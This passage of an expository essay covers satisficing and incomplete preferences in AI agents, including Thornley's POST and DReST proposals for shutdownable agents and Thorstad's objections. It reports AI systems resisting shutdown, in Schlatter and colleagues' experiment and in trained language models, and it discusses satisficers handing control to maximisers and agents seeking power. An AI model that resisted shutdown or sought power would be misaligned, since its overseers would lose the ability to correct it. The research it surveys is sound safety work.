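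Dominance doesn't automatically apply to such an agent, because the user may not want more or less of the quantities. But if the user prefers to pay less, buying the fruit for €9 when the same fruit is available for €8 is a dominated choice, even though the aspiration permits both. Since the agent's choice of action is free, it can also follow a rule against dominated choices. Dima and colleagues warn against optimising even a safety criterion too hard, but discarding dominated options is milder than searching the world for the cheapest fruit.

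### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models as they generate text. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The model needs no further training. The researchers first checked whether a threshold makes sense by having GPT-4 judge answers from a small model, Zephyr-7B. A reward model had scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless.

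SITAlign estimates, for each possible next token z (a word or part of one), the reward Qᵢ(z) that the finished answer would get on each objective i. It then gives the token a probability proportional to

π(z) · exp[(Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + … + λₙQₙ(z)) / β],

where π(z) is the original model's probability and β controls how far the method may depart from it. This contains a weighted sum, but nobody fixes the weights in advance. Each λ is zero when its threshold is met with room to spare and positive when the threshold would otherwise be missed. The exchange rates that the thresholds were supposed to avoid therefore return, and can change with every token.

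GPT-4 compared answers from SITAlign, and from a method that maximises a fixed weighted sum, with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the weighted-sum method's. When the objectives were helpfulness and humour, the improvement was about 10%. The weighted-sum method did better on the objective with the threshold, so part of SITAlign's gain comes from giving up harmlessness beyond the required level. A satisficer is supposed to do this, but it makes the two figures hard to compare.

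The thresholds apply to expected rewards, so a model can meet a threshold of −12 with an even mixture of answers that score −2 and −22. SITAlign also approximates the weights, so it may miss the threshold slightly. When λ is zero, the method ignores harmlessness and, like any weighted sum with a zero weight, can treat a dominated option as tied with a better one. A small minimum weight on every objective would break the tie in favour of the better option.

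### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong argues that satisficing is unstable in an agent that can change itself. Suppose the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9. One such plan might be to become a maximiser of the same utility. A maximiser should get at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so if remaining a satisficer meets the threshold, becoming a maximiser does too, and the agent would accept the change. The agent could also build a separate maximiser to do its work, and that maximiser might continue after the agent has reached its target.

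Critics reply that the agent has no reason to make the change either. This is true, but not very reassuring, because the satisficing rule doesn't determine what the agent will do. Setting an upper limit as well as a lower one is more effective. An agent that has to make between 9 and 11 paperclips would fail if it built a machine that made as many as possible.

MIRI replies that quantilizers can avoid the problem if the base distribution makes handing control to a maximiser very unlikely. If people would hand over control once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do it at most once in 100,000. The reply is weaker if the base distribution comes from software engineers, who build optimising systems all the time.

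Requiring a satisficer to discard dominated options makes Armstrong's problem worse. Suppose a parcel-delivery agent's only objectives are time and cost, and a maximiser would deliver the parcels faster and more cheaply. Handing control to the maximiser then dominates keeping it. An ordinary satisficer may hand over control, but one that discards dominated options must do so unless an even better option is available. To prevent this, designers have to add to the agent's objectives whatever they would lose, such as their ability to correct the agent.

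### Whether satisficers seek power

Alexander Turner argues in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that agents tend to seek power if they are "retargetable", even if they don't maximise. An agent is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it to different outcomes. Satisficers generally meet this condition, and Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also covers quantilizers.

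Suppose an agent can bring about four outcomes. In one it accepts shutdown, and the other three require it to keep running. Two of the four are satisfactory, and the agent picks one of those two at random. Three of the six possible satisfactory pairs include shutdown, and the agent accepts it half the time in those cases and never in the others. Averaged over all six pairs, it accepts shutdown a quarter of the time, as often as a maximiser would if its favourite outcome were equally likely to be any of the four. Lower standards make no difference, because the result depends on how many outcomes require the agent to keep running.

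The argument weights all possible goals equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. If they always make shutdown one of two satisfactory outcomes, the agent in the example accepts shutdown half the time instead of a quarter of the time. They can also choose the order in which the agent considers its options. An agent that takes the first satisfactory option will always obey an instruction to shut down if obeying is satisfactory and is the first option it considers. It could still act earlier to prevent anyone from giving the instruction, if a plan that includes doing so is also satisfactory.

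## What training produces

Most learned agents contain no rule against dominated choices. Their developers rely on training to make such choices rare, because an agent that keeps wasting time or money should earn less reward. How well this works depends on what happens during training and what the reward measures. Developers can also train an agent to have preferential gaps it would not otherwise have.

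### The argument from training pressure

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimisation removes any dominated behaviour that people could predict. Suppose the delivery agent pays $1 each time to swap D for F, F for E and E for D. Its programmers will object to the wasted $3, and a reinforcement learner will get less reward for making the swaps than for keeping D. An agent that can change itself may also notice the waste. Recognising the particular loss and having an easy way to avoid it is enough, even if nobody knows that circular preferences violate an axiom.

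The claim covers only predictable violations because perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, an agent might estimate how likely a mathematical conjecture is to be true, and then how likely the conjecture and a certain lemma are to both be true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the agent may give the pair a higher probability than it gave the conjecture alone, although two statements can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is. Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to make some errors of this kind, but not large ones that people could predict. If people can foresee an error, the agent should be able to find it too, and if the error does enough harm to the agent's goals, it is worth fixing.

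Arbital describes several ways an advanced agent might turn out to be incoherent. Training might make an agent very capable without removing one form of incoherence, although the agent's own reasoning would also have to leave it in place. Developers might run a fixed algorithm on a huge amount of computing power and prevent the system from improving itself. Some incoherence might also not disadvantage the agent. Arbital therefore advises against any safety plan that depends on advanced agents being coherent.

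The exception for harmless incoherence can cover incomplete preferences. An agent that follows Thornley's policy of remembering what it has turned down need not lose anything by having gaps in its preferences, so training has no losses to correct. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect advanced agents to have acyclic preferences than complete ones.

### What training can detect

Training can directly discourage a dominated choice only if the choice occurs during training and lowers the reward. Suppose A and A− appear on the same list in one booking out of 1,000, and the agent always takes A−. It wastes $10 on each of those bookings, or an average of one cent per booking overall. If the cost of an ordinary booking varies by $50, the developers won't notice that cent in the average reward. The agent can still learn from the bookings in which it makes the mistake, but there are few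 of them.

A reward that counts only hours and dollars can't train an agent to avoid the open truck from the earlier example. The reward must also count what the agent wastes.

An agent can even learn a dominated pattern from its reward. Suppose a judge gives the agent a point whenever it picks the route that wins on most of the criteria described earlier. The agent earns every point if its preferences among D, E and F are circular. If each training episode contains only one choice, the agent never incurs the $3 loss from going round the circle. A reward based on each route's total cost would discourage these preferences even in single choices.

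Agents also generalise from what they have seen. An agent that has learned to compare totals will probably avoid a worse copy of a route, even if the route is new to it. But an agent that has learned to avoid a carrier because it was usually expensive may do equally well in training and then reject that carrier even when its offer is the cheapest. Developers can't tell these agents apart by their training reward, so they need to test them on offers unlike those in training.

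### Where the pressure leads

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, sets out when the risk of losses would make an agent more coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it arises from many preferences taken together. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also want to avoid the loss by becoming coherent, and be able to change its preferences. It could instead conclude that losing money is good, since each trade that led to the loss seemed good.

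Developers can make the change on the agent's behalf. Grace doubts that coherence gives them much more reason to do so, because they already want the agent's preferences to match their own. They would stop the delivery agent's circular trades to keep the $3. The agent's preferences will be coherent only to the extent that the developers' own wishes are.

Grace also considers how an agent would change as it became more coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a single rate, such as twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or to want to ride a dolphin, although either desire could also be coherent. Grace also expects the agent to pursue its goals more forcefully because it wastes less. She compares a less coherent agent to a company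 that alternates between three chief executives, where one expands into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the core business.

This is a plausible account of how preferential gaps might disappear. The delivery agent's range of $15 to $25 an hour would shrink to a single rate, although the argument gives no reason for that rate to be $20 rather than $18. But there is pressure to narrow the range only if it causes waste, and the agent can avoid waste by remembering its earlier trades. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but leaves its strength open, allowing that it may often be too weak to matter.

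### Dominated and inconsistent choices in language models

The most direct evidence on dominance comes from Buchanan and Foster's tests, in which all twelve models favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk in every pair. The tests used 680 prompts per open-weight model and did not let the models reason before answering. They assume that the agent dislikes risk, since a consistent agent that enjoys risk could choose the other portfolio.

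The perfect scores come from averaging over both orders of the options, so a model could still choose the dominated portfolio in one order. Suppose a model's preference for the letter A adds 3 to that option's logit, while the better portfolio's quality adds only 1. The model then picks the better portfolio 98% of the time when it is option A, but only 12% of the time when it is option B. The better portfolio's average advantage across the two orders is still positive, so the model passes. Buchanan and Foster report that the letters mattered only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so, so the models they tested probably don't behave this way, even though the measure would miss it if they did.

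The models did much worse on the test that adds a clearly inferior third portfolio to the menu. A score of 1 means the addition doesn't change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If every comparison had the same score, Gemma's would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama's by a factor of about 1.2. A seller could use this effect to sway a close decision by adding an offer that nobody would accept.

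Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on sixteen questions from experiments with people, asking each question 100 times. One question offers two choices that lead to the same final amounts.

| Starting gift | Safe option | Gamble | Final amount if safe | Final amount if gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Gain $500 | Even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |
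| $2,000 | Lose $500 | Even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000 |

Most people take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, although both choices were in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B always took the safe option.

Neither choice is dominated on its own, but a trader who controls the wording could exploit an agent with these preferences. The trader describes the outcomes as gains and charges $1 to swap the gamble for the safe amount, then describes them as losses and charges another $1 to swap back. The agent ends up with the same gamble and $2 less. Bini and colleagues did not offer such trades, so their results show that the preferences are inconsistent but not that an agent would lose money this way.

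Six of the sixteen questions were about preferences over risk and time, and the other ten were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample. For each kind of answer, the table shows how many questions a model answered that way more than half the time.

| Model | Preference questions with human-like errors, out of 6 | Belief questions answered rationally, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
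| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models tended to be more rational about beliefs but more human-like about preferences. Claude 2 made the human-like error on one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. If more capable models simply had fewer inconsistencies, these counts would have fallen instead.

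Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be part of the cause. If raters share the inconsistency, they will reward answers that contain it. That would fit the training-pressure argument's exception for cases where training does not penalise a particular error. But they present this as a conjecture, and newer models have since overtaken all those they tested. They also define "rational" narrowly in the example above. They classify taking the gamble both times as neither rational nor human-like, although a risk-seeking expected-utility maximiser would do so.

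Other results vary with the task. Bini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chen, Liu and others in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more economically rational than people's in several areas. But every model that Chawla and colleagues tested showed the violations of strong stochastic transitivity described earlier.

### Errors of calculation and defects of preference

An agent may choose a dominated option because it has misjudged the options or because it has the wrong preferences. For example, if a chess program could force checkmate but plays a losing move, we infer that it misjudged the position, not that it prefers to lose. More search or more training on similar positions should help.

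The case is less clear for the delivery agent. If it books A− because it misread the bill as $90, showing it the correct totals will change its choice. If it learned from dispatchers who favoured a partner company, it will book A− even when it reads the totals correctly. More computation would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires a different reward. An agent that always takes the first route on the list has a third problem, since its choice depends on neither the totals nor the carrier.

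Bini and colleagues tried remedies that help separate these causes. Giving models a detailed procedure for maximising expected utility did not reduce their biases and sometimes worsened them. Telling them to act as rational investors who use expected utility helped, but reduced human-like answers to the preference questions by only 3–4%. This suggests that lacking the right method was not the models' only problem, but it does not prove that their preferences were at fault, because they may have applied the procedure incorrectly.

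*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a betting task with red boxes and boxes of another colour. It analysed the choices using a statistical model with separate terms for colour bias, distorted probabilities, risk aversion and consistency. All the language models distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even more likely and unlikely events as even less likely. GPT and Gemini were more cautious than people, while Claude and DeepSeek were more inclined to take risks.

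The statistical model can't establish that probability distortion is an error and risk aversion a preference, though they look that way. An agent that believes a 90% chance is 95% would place the same bets as one that knows the chance is 90% but weights it as 95%. Bini and colleagues count such weighting as a feature of preferences. Asking an agent to state the probability before it bets would help show whether it misjudges the probability or overweights it.

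Colour bias is easier to classify, because the colour of a box is no reason to bet on it. Gemini had the strongest bias towards red, and DeepSeek had a similarly strong bias against it. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found a comparable effect in financial advice, where cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed the investments language models recommended.

Training can also produce a consistent preference that nobody chose. Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's aversion to risk, β, which is the constant that multiplies the average squared return in their formula for a portfolio's value. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%. The formula ranks the second higher if β is below about 0.0046, so the models with the lowest estimates would choose it and those with the highest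 would choose the first. Neither portfolio dominates the other, and neither choice involves an arithmetic error. If an investor left the decision to a model, the choice would reflect whichever attitude to risk its training had produced.

### Preferences only between same-length trajectories

Training can also aim for a departure from completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, sets out the proposal mentioned earlier for agents that do not resist shutdown. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it is shut down. Thornley wants agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

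- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, an agent that writes a policy memo could score 6 or 7 by an early deadline, or 8 or 10 if it requests more time. An agent that satisfies POST prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8, but has no preference between an early 7 and a late 10. If it has to choose from all four, it picks a length at random and then gets the best score for that length.

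Thornley uses incomplete preferences because several theorems show that agents with complete preferences often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown. His agents choose randomly between some options, but they are not supposed to choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that an agent in the real world can rarely choose the length of its trajectory with certainty. It usually chooses between gambles, each with some chance of early shutdown and some chance of a longer run.

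To predict behaviour in such choices from POST, Thornley and colleagues assume that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to shift probability between them. It would be self-defeating, for example, to freely decide to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pay to bias the coin. They expect training to remove this behaviour from advanced agents, so their proposal relies on a version of the training-pressure argument but rejects its usual conclusion that preferences will be complete.

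Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. If gambles X and Y both give some chance to every length in a finite set L, the agent chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where each sum runs over the lengths l in L, and u(X | l) is the utility of X if the trajectory has length l. The rule resembles expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. The agent acts as if it could not affect when it is shut down.

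A prompt from a later experiment illustrates the rule. A language model drafting a speech can put some effort into making early shutdown less likely, but doing so lowers the quality of the speech.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

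An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds, but one that follows Neutrality+ does not, because changing them lowers the score at both lengths.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary rewards don't produce POST. If a longer run allows an agent to collect more, training teaches it to choose the longer run every time. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a length that it has already chosen often. In their experiments the agent collects coins on a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

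λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, m is the most it could collect at that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run earn the same before the discount.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the first part of the formula has these values.

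| Previous choices | Multiplier if the next run is long | Multiplier if the next run is short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Long, long | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Long, short | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over two rounds, an agent that always chooses the long run and collects as much as it can earns about 1.95. An agent that chooses between long and short by tossing a fair coin averages slightly more than 2. An agent that alternated between them would earn 2.05, so the method works only if the agent can't remember its earlier choices or tell the rounds apart. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the best policy chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

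They measure how evenly an agent chooses by the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. A 90–10 split scores 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47. They call this measure "neutrality", which is separate from the Neutrality+ rule. Their measure of usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available at the length it has chosen.

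In the main example, simple agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94. Each agent learned a single grid, so this tested only whether the DReST reward works at all.

### Results on new tasks

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to 5×5 squares, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. With two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, the DReST agents were respectively 11% and 18% more useful on the test grids than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

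The DReST agents scored 0.75 for neutrality with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, roughly what an agent would score by always choosing between the two lengths with probabilities of 79% and 21%. The ordinary agents scored zero.

The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also applies DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training used 2,048 prompts like the policy memo, with a better and a worse option at each of two lengths. On 500 prompts about other kinds of tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both almost always took the better option for the length they chose.

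A harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the speech, in which the models could give something up to make a longer run more likely. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were guaranteed.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
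| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

DReST moved Llama from 0.42 down to 0.23. If it had simply made the models more random, Llama would have moved towards 0.5. But neither model satisfies Neutrality+, which requires an agent never to give anything up for such a change. The remaining risk depends on how developers use the model. The trained Qwen influences shutdown on about 1% of these prompts if they always take its most likely answer, but on about 30% if they sample from its probabilities, as is common.

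The researchers also ran a control in which influencing shutdown gave a better score at both lengths, so refusing was a dominated choice by the scores in the prompt. The trained Qwen favoured influencing shutdown, as Neutrality+ requires. The trained Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown, and also avoided it when doing so required no sacrifice. Llama seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone" than to the intended rule. That may reassure someone worried about shutdown, but training for a gap created a new violation of dominance.

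### Whether random choice shows a gap

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. This definition does not distinguish a preferential gap from a tie.

POST as a whole requires gaps if the agent's preferences are transitive, because the agent prefers an early 7 to an early 6 but has no preference between either one and a late 10. To apply the small-improvement test to a trained agent, a tester should pair each early score separately with the late 10 and check that the agent chooses at random in both cases.

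Thornley and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this test, but they trained new agents for each coin value. They fixed one coin's value at 1, varied the other from 0.01 to 100, and left out the division by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. The result shows that developers don't have to balance the rewards exactly to produce random choice, but not how an agent trained with one value would respond to another.

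The reward also gives an agent without gaps a reason to choose at random. Somebody playing rock paper scissors may randomise because any pattern would lose games, not because they can't rank the moves. Likewise, an agent that wants as much DReST reward as possible and can't remember its earlier choices should pick a length at random.

The shutdown test is better evidence, since an agent that maximised its expected score would have changed the odds. But another agent with ties could also pass. Suppose it values each result by its score as a fraction of the best score it could have earned at that length. In the speech example, leaving the odds alone is worth 1 at either length. Changing them is worth 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.7 × 8/9, or about 0.85, so this agent also leaves them alone.

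The difference would appear after a mistake. Suppose the agent has spoiled its early draft, so it would get half of the best possible score if shut down early and all of it if shut down late. Early and late shutdown are equally likely. The agent can raise the chance of late shutdown to 90% by giving up 5 percentage points of its score, whether shutdown then comes early or late.

| Action | Fraction if early | Fraction if late | Expected fraction | Sum of fractions |
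|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Change the odds | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

The agent with ties gives something up to delay shutdown, while an agent that follows Neutrality+ does not. Developers may also want to shut down an agent that has just made a mistake, so it would be useful to add this case to the tests.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that POST makes agents perform worse. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a DReST agent presses it half the time. Both can score 1 for usefulness, because that measure takes the length of the game as given. If the short game is worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and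 the DReST agent averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could be worth any amount.

Thorstad compares the DReST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would rather have kept the money. This person ignores that paying the tax makes jail less likely. The DReST agent likewise does its best for each trajectory length but ignores that it can choose the better length.

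Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that always preferred the longer game would violate POST. The 11% and 18% gains are in performance at a given game length, so they do not address Thorstad's objection.

Thornley's general reply to worries about performance is that agents that follow Neutrality+ can still be useful. Outside simple games, nearly every action leaves some chance of each length, so the agent compares what the plans achieve at each length and has no reason to choose at random between a good plan and a bad one. For most work, such as choosing a cheaper delivery route, the agent would behave like an ordinary one.

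But this does not remove the loss in Thorstad's example. Suppose pressing the button raises the chance of a long game from 1% to 99%, but leaves no time to collect the one coin available in a short game.

| Action | Coins if short | Coins if long | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | 100 | 1.99 |

An agent that follows Neutrality+ never presses the button, because leaving it alone is better in a short game and equally good in a long one. The proposal is meant to produce this behaviour, since pressing the button would mean giving something up to stay in operation. However, the agent does even worse than the one that tosses a coin. This loss is acceptable if a person can press the button when more time would be worthwhile. It is much greater if the agent works alone and has to decide how long a job should take.

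Thorstad also doubts that developers need to make this trade-off. An agent that cares about human wishes may want to continue by default but stop when someone asks, just as Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds in the street but drops it on command. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time while solving maths problems. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

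These points are good reasons to try clear instructions first, but they are weaker as objections to POST, which Cullen and colleagues intend as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals. An agent that does not care what people want has no reason to respond to a request as the dog does. POST might still work for such an agent, because developers can easily observe the length of a run and so reward the right behaviour accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether POST is easier to instil than good goals. They also plan to test how much agents that satisfy Neutrality+ achieve, counting everything the agents collect.
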